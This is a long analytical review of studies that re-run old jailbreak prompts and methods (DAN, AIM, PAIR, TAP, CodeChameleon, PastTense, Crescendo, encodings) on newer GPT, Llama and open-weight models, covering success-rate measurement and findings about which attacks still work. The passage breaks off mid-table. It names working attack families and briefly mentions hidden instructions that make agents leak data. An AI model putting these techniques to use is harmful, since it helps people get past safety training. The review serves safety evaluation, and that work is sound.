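# Re-testing Old Jailbreak Prompts on Newer Versions of Language Models

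## What does re-testing an old jailbreak measure?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls whatever this safety training teaches the model to avoid "restricted behaviors". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. In the paper's definition, the attacker modifies a request for a restricted behavior and submits it through the ordinary chat interface, with no access to the model's weights or training data.

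Re-testing an old jailbreak means running it again on a later version of the same model. Users have shared jailbreaks since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and developers have trained their models against them for nearly as long. Whether that training appears to hold depends on what the tester runs again and what the tester compares the result with.

### Templates and archives

Many jailbreaks that people post online are templates, reusable texts into which a user can insert any forbidden question. HarmBench, a public set of test prompts, has a section built this way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,212 of its prompts, each putting one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 templates. A count of prompts can therefore greatly overstate the number of distinct jailbreaks.

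Re-testing needs old prompts in their original wording, and several public archives hold them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents the best known, a collection of 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, gathered from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. One of those websites, JailbreakChat, let users vote on which prompts worked. It stopped updating after May 2023. Researchers have since assembled benchmarks such as HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which combine harmful requests with ready-made attacks.

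A drawback of a public archive is that developers can read it too. Chang and colleagues trained their own small models with Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe. Its safety data already contained jailbreaks that other researchers had collected online, so Chang and colleagues dropped every test prompt that overlapped with the training data. Outsiders cannot make the same check on a commercial provider's closed model. An archived prompt may fail on such a model simply because the model was trained on that prompt or a close copy.

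### Snapshots, aliases, upgrades and updates

A re-test also needs to identify the later version precisely. A snapshot is a dated, fixed release of a model, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, the GPT-3.5 release of November 6, 2023. An alias is an undated name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time, so a result under an alias means little without the date of the test. Shen and colleagues chose dated snapshots for their commercial models so that others could reproduce the results.

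In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between upgrades and updates from software engineering. They define an upgrade as a significant version change or major improvement in which a new model replaces an old one, and an update as a smaller, gradual change within one version. They count the step from gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 to gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 as an upgrade and treat the alias gpt-3.5-turbo as a continuously updated model.

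Liu and colleagues use "upgrade" both for the step between the two GPT-3.5 snapshots, which are dated less than three months apart, and for the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, two generations of Meta's openly released models. A jailbreak that still works after the first kind of step has survived a much smaller change than one that still works after the second.

There is less evidence on updates than on upgrades. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from late January 2024, but for lack of time they ran only misclassification attacks, which try to make a model mislabel a sentence. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*. Their GPT-3.5 results changed on February 16, 2024, the day OpenAI moved the alias from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one, so users received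 an upgrade under an unchanged name. They also saw small fluctuations afterwards and suspected unannounced updates. That is possible, but success rates also vary by chance from one run to the next.

### The success rate and what to compare it with

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model gives the forbidden answer. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides which responses count. Judges apply different standards. Wei and colleagues accept any on-topic response, whatever its quality, while Shen and colleagues require that the response answer the question and not merely describe its subject. These differences make ASRs from different studies hard to compare, as do disagreements between judges who apply the same standard.

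The number of tries matters as much. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that some studies score one response per question, while others draw many and count a success if any is harmful. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, a number they take from a published experiment, is 98%. A tester who gave the old version one try per question and the new version fifty could report a decline in safety even if both versions were equally safe.

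Even with the judge and the number of tries held fixed, an ASR is hard to interpret on its own, because models answer some "forbidden" questions without any jailbreak. The share they answer when asked directly, called the baseline rate, is often high. Chu and colleagues asked eight models 160 forbidden questions directly and got baseline rates between 31% and 52%. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed those questions and found that many were hardly harmful. Of the ten on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would not violate it.

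Suppose a tester has 100 forbidden questions and one template. Version 1 answers 40 of the questions when asked directly and 70 when they are put inside the template. On version 2, the template's ASR falls from 70% to 40%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Answers when asked directly | Answers inside the template | Share of refusals the template removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40 | 70 | 50% |
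| Version 2, case A | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Version 2, case B | 10 | 40 | 33% |

In case A, the new version is no stricter about the questions, but it now resists the template, which no longer yields any extra answers. In case B, the template still yields 30 extra answers, as before, and the ASR fell because the new version refuses more of the questions with or without the template. Someone who reported only the ASR would describe both cases as the same success against the jailbreak.

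The last column follows the performance drop rate, a measure that Liu and colleagues use. It is the refusal rate without the attack minus the refusal rate with it, divided by the refusal rate without it. For version 1, that is (60 − 30) / 60. This ratio can also mislead, because a model that refuses almost nothing has few refusals for an attack to remove. Liu and colleagues note that two GPT-4 snapshots had low drop rates mainly because their refusal rates were low to begin with. Reporting both refusal rates is safer, and readers can calculate the ratio from them.

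The share of questions a model answers without a jailbreak also varies by subject. Shen and colleagues found that the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of questions on illegal activity when asked directly and 51.7% when the questions were put inside jailbreak templates. For political lobbying, it answered 96.7% directly and 89.6% with a template, so the jailbreaks slightly reduced the attacker's success. An average over all subjects mixes questions the model answers only with a jailbreak with questions it would answer anyway.

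An ASR well below the baseline can show that the template itself has become a reason for the model to refuse. For example, Llama 3 answered 39% of Chu and colleagues' questions when asked directly, but almost none when they were placed inside AIM, a popular template from 2023. Chu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from attacks they transferred to the Llama models from another model, and suggest that these models may detect features of a jailbreak as well as the harmful request.

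### The attacks that recur

Persona prompts are the oldest type in the archives. They tell the model to play a character who doesn't have to follow the provider's rules. The best-known examples are DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", and AIM, which was among the three prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat when Chu and colleagues made their selection.

Encoding jailbreaks disguise the request, for instance by writing it in Base64, a standard scheme for representing data as plain characters, or translating it into a language such as Zulu that safety training covers thinly. According to Wei and colleagues, these jailbreaks work because the model learned the encoding from its vast training corpus, but its safety training probably contained no requests in that form.

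The remaining three are automated methods, which produce prompts instead of being prompts.

- GPTFuzz starts from templates that people wrote and changes them at random. It then tests the variants on the target model and uses a model to evaluate the results.
- PAIR sets one language model to write jailbreaks and a second to score the target's responses. The first model then revises its prompt in light of the score.
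- TAP works like PAIR but explores several lines of attack as a branching tree. An additional evaluator discards candidates that look unlikely to succeed.

GPTFuzz builds its prompts from old templates, whereas PAIR and TAP need none. A defense that looks for familiar wording therefore weakens GPTFuzz more than TAP. When Chu and colleagues placed Prompt-Guard, a small filter that detects jailbreak prompts, in front of their eight models, the average attack success rate of GPTFuzz fell from 55% to 1%, while that of TAP fell only from 64% to 59%.

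### Three ways to run the test again

In the simplest design, a replay, the tester sends the archived prompt word for word to the later version. This shows whether that version blocks a known text, which is worth knowing because most people who misuse a jailbreak will copy it from somewhere. If the prompt fails, however, that is weak evidence of anything more general. The developer may have repaired the underlying weakness, or the model may have learned to recognize that particular prompt, and the replay gives the same result in both cases. A successful replay is much easier to interpret, because it means a public text, perhaps years old, still works unchanged.

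Replaying many prompts also makes it possible to calculate a carry-over rate. Chang and colleagues call a prompt reliably vulnerable on a model if it succeeds at least 90% of the time, and they measure what share of the prompts that are reliably vulnerable on one model are also reliably vulnerable on a second. They compared models they had trained themselves, but the measure works equally well for successive versions of a model. The threshold is strict, so a prompt whose success rate falls from 95% to 85% counts as lost even though it would still be useful to an attacker.

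A reworded replay sends a paraphrase of the archived prompt to test whether the new version blocks variants of the text or only the text itself. Shen and colleagues paraphrased prompts by translating them from English into Chinese and back, having a language model rephrase them, and introducing typing errors into 1%, 5% or 10% of the words. If the original fails and a light paraphrase succeeds, the new version has learned to block something close to the exact wording. The tester has to account for the number of tries, since ten paraphrases of one prompt give the model ten chances to comply, while the plain replay gave it one.

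In a regenerated attack, the tester uses the old method, such as PAIR, to write new prompts against the later version. This tests whether the weakness behind the attack remains once the old prompts no longer work. Success rates for old and new prompts can differ widely. Chu and colleagues found that prompts PAIR had developed against another model, Vicuna, succeeded on Llama 2 in 24% of cases, below Llama 2's baseline rate of 31%. Prompts that PAIR developed against Llama 2 itself succeeded in 48%. A tester who saw only the first figure would conclude that PAIR does not work on Llama 2. Vicuna and Llama 2 are different models, not versions of one model, but re-testing only old prompts on a new version can mislead in the same way.

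If an automated search generates new prompts that succeed on the new version, the method still works, but it may have found a different weakness from the one it exploited before. The attack can also get stronger between tests. PAIR, for example, is stronger with a 2026 attacker model than with a 2023 one, so a fair comparison keeps the attacker model and the number of search steps constant.

### When an attack counts as reopened

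Some re-tests find that a later version is easier to jailbreak than the one before it. Comparing two versions can show only that the newer one is more vulnerable, perhaps to an attack that nobody had ever blocked. A reopened attack is one that worked on one version, failed on a later one and worked again on a version after that, so identifying one requires testing at least three versions.

To show that a jailbreak has reopened, a tester must also use the same attack on every version. If a replayed prompt works on the first version and fails on the second, a regenerated attack that works on the third doesn't show a reopening, because it is a different attack. A paraphrase that gets past the second version doesn't show one either, because that version still blocks the original prompt.

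Trying each prompt once per version is also not enough. If a prompt succeeds half the time on an unchanged model, three tries will produce the sequence success, failure, success one time in eight on average. A tester with an archive of hundreds of such prompts would wrongly count dozens of attacks as "reopened".

Liu and colleagues' study is one of the few to include the three GPT-3.5 snapshots of June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024, because they tested each one by name. The alias switched directly from the June snapshot to the January one, so a tester who relied on it would have missed the November snapshot.

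## What happened to the first ChatGPT jailbreaks when the model was updated?

In mid-2023, developers using OpenAI's API could choose between the March and June versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared these versions on tasks such as mathematics, programming and opinion surveys. They also tested one jailbreak on all four versions, making theirs one of the first studies to re-test a jailbreak after an update.

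### One persona prompt on two versions

The jailbreak was AIM, then the top-voted prompt on JailbreakChat, in which the model plays a chatbot with no morals. Chen and colleagues put together 100 sensitive questions and asked each one with and without AIM. They labeled every response by hand, counting only direct answers. They set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to 0.1, so each model nearly always gave its most likely response.

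| | Answers when asked directly | Answers inside AIM | Share of refusals AIM removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21 | 78 | 72% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5 | 31 | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2 | 100 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8 | 96 | 96% |

GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak with AIM. It also answered fewer questions without AIM, but this lower baseline explains little of the change. With AIM, GPT-4 answered 78 questions before the update and 31 after it, in June. If AIM had still removed 72% of refusals, the June version would have answered about 74, so the lower baseline accounts for only about 4 of the 47 lost answers. The June version still answered six times as many questions with AIM as without it.

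GPT-3.5 hardly changed. The drop from 100 successful jailbreaks to 96 could easily be chance, because if both versions were equally vulnerable, four failures in 200 attempts would all fall on the same version about 12% of the time. The rise in direct answers from 2 to 8 is also weak evidence of a change, although Chen and colleagues took it to mean that GPT-3.5 had become less conservative.

They measured chance variation on another task by giving an opinion survey twice to each version of GPT-3.5. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7.0%. They reported no such repeat for the jailbreak, and few later studies of changing models have reported one either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites these two figures as the closest published counterpart to its own comparison of a model with itself.

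Chen and colleagues think GPT-4 resisted AIM better in June because OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. Another of their findings suggests a different explanation, that the June version had become worse at following instructions of any kind. When they told GPT-4 to respond to the sensitive questions without apologizing or mentioning that it was an AI, the March version complied on 74% of the questions and the June version on 19%. A persona prompt is largely a list of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less reliably will also stay in character less reliably. To the extent that this explains the result, AIM's decline was a side effect, and a later version that followed instructions better could become vulnerable to AIM again.

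Worse role-playing can't fully explain why AIM worked less often on the June version of GPT-4, because that version also answered fewer questions when asked directly, with no persona to maintain. It refused more in general, answering only 22.1% of the opinion survey, down from 97.6%. Putting harmless questions inside AIM would have helped to separate these explanations, since a model that had only become worse at playing roles would drop the character and answer, while a model that had learned to refuse AIM would still refuse. Chen and colleagues didn't try this, but a larger study later did something similar.

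### From one prompt to 55

AIM alone could not show how an update affects jailbreaks in general, because it was the most popular prompt on a public website and therefore the one the model's developer was most likely to know about.

Users, meanwhile, kept rewriting their prompts. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found that newer versions of DAN succeeded more often than older ones, and that the latest succeeded in all 200 attempts. Its authors say the older versions did worse because OpenAI had gradually noticed their patterns and started to ban them. That is plausible, but the later versions may simply have been better jailbreaks. Only running the same prompts on several versions of the model could distinguish these explanations.

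Shen and colleagues tested a sample of jailbreaks from their archive. To avoid testing many copies of the same text, they first measured how similar each pair of jailbreaks was, based on how many single-character edits would turn one into the other. They linked the pairs above a similarity threshold and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 groups, which they call communities. Most were small, and the prompts in these small communities circulated for an average of 42 days.

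The test used the 11 largest communities. One contains the original DAN and its close variants. Prompts in others tell the model to simulate a "developer mode", answer as two opposed characters, or treat the conversation as taking place in a fictional world. AIM is among the most characteristic words of another community, so this study probably partly overlaps with Chen and colleagues' test. From each community, Shen and colleagues took the earliest prompt, the latest, the one most similar to the rest, and two at random, for 55 templates in total.

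The researchers based their questions on 13 scenarios forbidden by OpenAI's usage policy, including fraud, malware, hate speech and tailored legal advice. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each scenario, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They put all 390 questions into each of the 55 templates and asked each combination five times, which produced 107,250 responses per model.

That is too many to label by hand, so they used ChatGLM, a small open model, as the judge. They showed it 15 labeled examples and tested it on 400 responses they had labeled themselves. It matched their labels about 90% of the time.

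### The November 2023 snapshot

Shen and colleagues ran the test on three snapshots of GPT-3.5, dated March 1, June 13 and November 6, 2023. They also tested 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller communities.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Baseline rate | 55 templates, average ASR | 55 templates, highest ASR | 129 other prompts, average ASR | 129 other prompts, highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
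| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Almost nothing changed between March and June, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for AIM on GPT-3.5. The two studies together suggest that OpenAI made GPT-4 more resistant months before it did the same for GPT-3.5.

On the March snapshot, 37 of the 55 jailbreak templates had an attack success rate above 80%, but by the November snapshot, 39 had a rate below 10%.

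The 99.8% and 47.7% in the fourth column come from different prompts. Shen and colleagues say that the most effective prompts on the earlier snapshots were among those that fell below 10%. An attacker could still reach 47.7% on the new snapshot by choosing the best of the 55 templates for it.

The judge adds some uncertainty to the low figures. Based on the paper's reported accuracy, precision and recall, it misclassified about one in seven non-answers as answers in the hand-labeled sample. At that error rate, a model that refused everything would appear to have an ASR of 14%, more than the 10.3% that Shen and colleagues measured. The judge's error rate must have been lower on the November responses, perhaps because they contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. Some of the 10.3% may still be false successes, but an error of this size can't explain a fall from 67% to 10%.

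At least five of the 55 templates were posted after the release of the snapshot that was supposed to have blocked them. The archive runs to December 2023, and in five of the 11 communities the latest prompt dates from after November 6. The paper doesn't break down the results by date, so it is unclear whether the snapshot resisted only texts that existed before its release or also new variants of them.

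It is also unclear how OpenAI learned about the prompts. Most had been on public websites for months. Shen and colleagues also disclosed their findings to OpenAI but don't say when, so some of the improvement might be a response to their study.

Of the 129 prompts from the smaller communities, 50 had an attack success rate above 80% in March, but only three did on the November snapshot. Two of the three came from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a website where users share prompts. So OpenAI had stopped the famous prompts and also most of the obscure ones that had worked well.

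The absence of survivors among the 55 popular templates is weak evidence that the three survived because few people knew about them. Three survivors in 129 is a rate of 2.3%, and at that rate a sample of 55 would contain no survivors about 27% of the time. Some Discord users did, however, ask others not to post their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

### What the refusal to add 1 and 1 suggests

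Shen and colleagues took templates that no longer worked and replaced the forbidden question with a harmless one, such as what 1 + 1 is. The November snapshot still refused to answer.

The template must have caused that refusal, because nothing in the question could have. This rules out the more encouraging explanation of the November results, that the model had become better at recognizing disguised harmful requests. A model that had improved in this way would have refused the harmful request but answered the sum.

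The baseline rates in the table support the same conclusion. When asked directly, the November snapshot answered about 162 of the 390 questions, slightly more than the March snapshot. When the questions were placed inside a jailbreak template, it answered about 40 on average, so using a template now made an answer less likely.

Chen and colleagues could hardly have detected this effect, because GPT-3.5 answered only 2 to 8 of their questions directly, which left almost no answers for a template to turn into refusals. Shen and colleagues' set included subjects such as financial and legal advice, on which GPT-3.5 usually answered without a jailbreak. A high baseline answer rate is usually a flaw in a set of forbidden questions, but it let them detect the extra refusals.

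Shen and colleagues hypothesize that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Their check can't show whether OpenAI put a separate filter in front of the model to reject prompts that resemble known jailbreaks or trained the model itself to refuse them, because either would produce a refusal to add 1 and 1. The safeguard seems to have depended heavily on wording, since Shen and colleagues got blocked prompts past it by changing a few words.

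For this check, the paper doesn't report how many templates the researchers tried, how often the model refused, or any comparison with the earlier snapshots. The March snapshot might also have refused to do sums inside these templates, but that is unlikely because the most effective ones had got it to answer nearly every forbidden question.

A filter that reacts to the template and is broad enough to catch new persona jailbreaks might also reject some harmless role-play. When Shen and colleagues mapped their whole collection by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. They could have used the collection's 13,735 regular prompts to measure how often safeguards reject harmless requests, but the paper reports no such test.

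### Online for 240 days

According to the study's abstract, five prompts reached an attack success rate of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest "has persisted online for over 240 days". That figure is how long the prompt was available online, so it doesn't show that OpenAI left a known vulnerability open for eight months.

The 240 days describe how long the prompt circulated, and appear to come from the dates on which users posted it. The success rates come from the March 2023 snapshots of the two models, so they don't show how the prompt performed on newer versions that OpenAI released while it was still online. In the study's results, the most effective prompts no longer worked on the November snapshot of GPT-3.5.

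How long the jailbreaks kept working depended on which version of the model people used. For GPT-3.5, the snapshots show only that most of the templates still worked on the June 13 version and failed on the November 6 one. Developers who requested the November snapshot by name had the new protection from its release. Those who used the alias gpt-3.5-turbo continued to receive the June snapshot until February 16, 2024, more than three months later, so jailbreaks that OpenAI had blocked in the November snapshot could still work for them.

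### The switch to a new snapshot in February 2024

Chu and colleagues were testing GPT-3.5 through the alias every two weeks when OpenAI switched it from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one. Their study, a later version of which is *JailbreakRadar* (Chu et al., 2025), covers many kinds of attack, so the tests could show which kinds became less effective after the switch.

Human-written jailbreaks declined, and so did most of the encoding attacks. The automated methods GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP stayed fairly stable.

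Shen and colleagues dated their snapshots but not their tests, so the protection they found could have come with the November snapshot, or from a single filter that OpenAI placed in front of all its models after they had tested the older snapshots. But with such a filter, human-written jailbreaks should already have been failing on the June snapshot when Chu and colleagues began their tests. The jailbreaks became less effective only when the alias moved to a newer snapshot, which suggests that OpenAI introduced the protection version by version.

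GPTFuzz builds on human-written templates, so a safeguard that recognized the general form of a persona jailbreak should have weakened it too, as the Prompt-Guard filter did. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two snapshots seems to have been narrower, affecting the original texts more than altered versions of them. The results for PAIR and TAP are less surprising, because OpenAI could not have collected their prompts in advance.

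The decline of the encoding attacks is harder to interpret. An encoding is a general technique, so blocking it requires more than recognizing a few popular texts. OpenAI may have extended its safety training to encoded requests. But these attacks also depend on the model's ability to read the encoding, so the ASR would fall if the new version read it less well, even if nobody had made the model safer. Asking the new version to decode harmless sentences would show which had happened.

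The February change also differed from the one that Shen and colleagues found, which was between the June and November snapshots. Liu and colleagues later found the November snapshot harder to jailbreak than either the June or the January one. Chu and colleagues' results show that the January snapshot was more resistant than the June one to human-written attacks, but not whether it kept all of the protection that OpenAI had introduced in November.

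Chu and colleagues' GPT-4 results barely changed over the same series of tests. This makes it less likely that the decline on GPT-3.5 came from a change in their procedure, such as a stricter judge, because that should have affected both models. GPT-4 may still have had weaknesses to fix, since an attack that succeeds at the same rate every two weeks has not been blocked.

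## Which old jailbreaks still work on the models of 2025 and 2026?

The persona prompts that OpenAI had largely blocked on GPT-3.5 by November 2023 also fail on its newer models. Several other old attacks still work, and one of them succeeded more often on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-5.1. These results come from *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. It sent the same prompts to every model, so its results show how well each attack worked from one version to the next.

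### Eleven methods on twelve models

Huang and colleagues wrote 60 harmful questions, ten each on harassment, hate, illegal acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Applying each method to each question gave 660 prompts. They count an attack as successful only if the model understands the harmful request and answers it completely. By this standard, none of the 12 models answered any of the questions in the baseline test, which asked them directly.

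Responses to jailbreaks often contain material that has little to do with the question, such as code or a story requested in the prompt, and this can mislead a judge. Huang and colleagues built a judge, JailMeter, that splits a response into pieces, keeps those relevant to the original question, and judges only those. To compare models, they trained a smaller model to imitate this process. The smaller model matched human labels on 95% of 330 test responses, none of which was a plain refusal.

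The measured success rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. Human labelers found 73 successful jailbreaks among those 330 responses. The precision and recall figures that Huang and colleagues report imply that the judge from Chu et al.'s *JailbreakRadar* marked 305 as successful, while the one from StrongREJECT marked about 26. The success rates below are therefore not comparable with those from studies that used a more lenient judge.

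The table gives the success rates, in percent, for five of the GPT models. The last row is the average over all 11 methods.

| Method | How it works | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Uses persona prompts that people wrote and shared | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | Has a model revise the prompt after each response | 31.7 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 3.3 |
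| ICA | Shows the model examples of harmful answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| DeepInception | Places the request inside nested fictional scenes | 40.0 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| DRA | Conceals the request so that the model reassembles it | 36.7 | 1.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| CodeChameleon | Encrypts the request inside a programming task | 28.3 | 23.3 | 53.3 | 15.0 | 38.3 |
| CodeAttack | Rewrites the request as code | 30.0 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
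| Crescendo | Starts a harmless conversation and escalates it | 16.7 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| I-FSJ | Combines example answers with special formatting markers | 48.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PastTense | Asks how people did something in the past | 21.7 | 16.7 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| JSP | Splits the request over several messages | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 24.7 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

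Huang and colleagues conclude that success rates fall in newer models and that the trend is particularly clear within a model family. The GPT results broadly support this, although GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o.

CodeChameleon accounts for 23 of the 35 successes on GPT-5.2, up from 9 of 44 on GPT-5.1. The other ten methods together fell from 35 successes to 12. If the two models were equally vulnerable to CodeChameleon, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. But this was the largest rise among the 11 methods, so luck may have played some part. The attack doesn't count as reopened, because it had never stopped working.

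PastTense is a much simpler attack that uses no persona, code or encryption. It worked on all five models in the table, and more often on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-3.5.

The Llama results don't show the same decline. The average success rate was 5.0% on Llama 2, 6.5% on Llama 3, 7.1% on Llama 3.1 and 4.7% on Llama 3.2. A third of the successes on Llama 2 came from I-FSJ, which Huang and colleagues probably optimized against that model. Without I-FSJ, Llama 2 has the lowest rate of the four, at 3.7%, so only the GPT results are evidence of steady improvement.

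The way the prompts were developed also limits the conclusions. Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 or GPT-4o-mini wherever a method needed a model to develop its prompts, and sent the same prompts to all 12 models. PAIR's 3.3% success rate on GPT-5.2 therefore comes from prompts developed with one of those two models, and a fresh run of PAIR against GPT-5.2 might do better. This probably affects Crescendo most, because it normally builds each message on the target's previous reply.

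GPT-5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's latest model. The company released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July.

### Why a small model can look safe

Jailbreaks succeeded less often on some small models in the test than on larger ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the small models' weaker abilities. A complex jailbreak requires the model to carry out several steps. A small model often fails to follow them and produces something incoherent or off topic, so the attack fails even though the model never refused.

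OpenAI's two open models, GPT-oss-20b and GPT-oss-120b, allow a fairly clean test of the effect of model size, since they came out together and differ mainly in size. DRA succeeded in 3.3% of cases on the smaller model and 15.0% on the larger one, while CodeAttack succeeded in 5.0% and 11.7%. Both methods require the model to work out a disguised request. PAIR and Crescendo use ordinary language, and both succeeded more often on the smaller model.

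Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) show a similar pattern. JSP, which requires the model to piece together a question from several messages, succeeded in 1.7% of cases on the smaller model and 23.3% on the larger one. PAIR succeeded in 16.7% of cases on the smaller model and 5.0% on the larger one. The smaller model was therefore easier to jailbreak when it could follow the prompt.

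Developers keep making small models more capable, so a later version could become vulnerable to an old attack simply by learning to follow it.

### Open models in the MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, ran known single-message attacks on a different set of eight open-weight models (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Three were small, including Qwen 2.5 7B, and five were larger, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

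One study sent 264 harmful prompts across 11 subjects, first directly and then in jailbreak form. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that the study calls the resilience gap. The 11.08% is not a typical baseline, because the study used only prompts that at least two of 12 models had already answered unsafely.

The three small models had a mean gap of about 21 points. The mean across all eight models was 7.57 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

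Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for these negative gaps. The models may have recognized the jailbreak and refused because of it, as GPT-3.5 apparently did when it refused to add 1 and 1. They may also have failed to understand the altered prompt, or the judge may have failed to understand the response. The results don't show which of these happened, and only the first would mean that a safeguard had worked.

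The gap was 19.8 points in v0.5, the previous version of the benchmark, and 7.57 in v1.0. Maple and colleagues changed the models, the harmful prompts, the attacks and the judge between versions, so they warn against reading the drop as progress. The choice of models alone could account for the difference, since the small models in v1.0 have almost the same gap as the whole set in v0.5.

The judge's errors are another reason for caution. On a sample labeled by people, it marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe. At those error rates, even a model that never gave an unsafe response would have had a measured unsafe-response rate of about 38% on the benchmark, twice what Maple and colleagues measured under attack. The judge must have been more accurate on the benchmark than on the sample, but nobody knows by how much. Maple and colleagues advise against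 treating the unsafe-response rates as precise.

The attacks had the largest effect on subjects where models otherwise gave the fewest unsafe responses. Unsafe responses about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. For sexual content, which had the highest baseline, the rate fell slightly, from 20.31% to 17.67%. A test that includes many subjects with high baselines will therefore tend to find smaller effects from jailbreaks.

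Results also varied by type of attack. Role-play and template jailbreaks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for the answer in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording each succeeded 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, little more than the baseline. MLCommons doesn't publish the individual attacks, so outsiders can't tell how many of the successful role-play prompts were old.

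### DAN and other role-play

Huang and colleagues recorded no successful DAN jailbreaks on any GPT model after GPT-3.5, but role-play was the most effective category in the MLCommons benchmark. An earlier test of commercial products suggests a way both results could be true.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested 17 popular chat products for *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. The results date from November 10, 2024, so they describe products that ran on older models. The team used each product's default model, entered the prompts by hand and checked every response. It wrote five prompts for each type of attack and tried each prompt five times.

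DAN succeeded in 7.5% to 9.2% of attempts, depending on the kind of harmful content requested. Prompts that assigned the model another character, such as an unethical scientist, succeeded in 48.5% to 69.9%. Prompts that embedded the request in a story succeeded most often, in 52.1% to 73.9% of attempts.

DAN is a role-play prompt, so the products had not become resistant to role-play in general. Unit 42 suggest that developers trained their models specifically against DAN. This fits Shen and colleagues' evidence that GPT-3.5 had started to refuse the templates themselves. An average of about 8% across 17 products doesn't show how many were still vulnerable, because one or two products that failed nearly every time could account for the whole average.

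A later comparison, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), found less uniform results for DAN. Single attempts never succeeded on GPT-4o and succeeded 0.2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4. On Llama 3, they succeeded 30.8% of the time, and repeated attempts raised this to 57%. Huang and colleagues found no DAN successes on Llama 3, but the two studies may have used different DAN prompts as well as different judges.

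Old persona templates can also remain useful for stealing data. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes a test of whether hidden instructions could make AI agents leak private data. Several of the most effective templates had been public since at least 2023, and the top 20 succeeded in 5% to 15% of runs. Training a model to refuse harmful questions may do little to prevent this, since sending data to a web address is often a legitimate task.

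### Prompts from six periods

Jailbreak Archaeology, a test by the AI safety research program Failure First, is the most direct attempt to compare attacks by age. It consists of 64 prompts from six periods, from the DAN prompts of 2022 to attacks on reasoning models in 2025. It is small and has not been peer-reviewed. The researchers tested eight models, but three received only prompts from the most recent period.

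They began with five prompts from each of five periods and two small models.

| Type and period of attack | Llama 3.2 (3.2B) | DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, 2022–23 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Encodings, 2023 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
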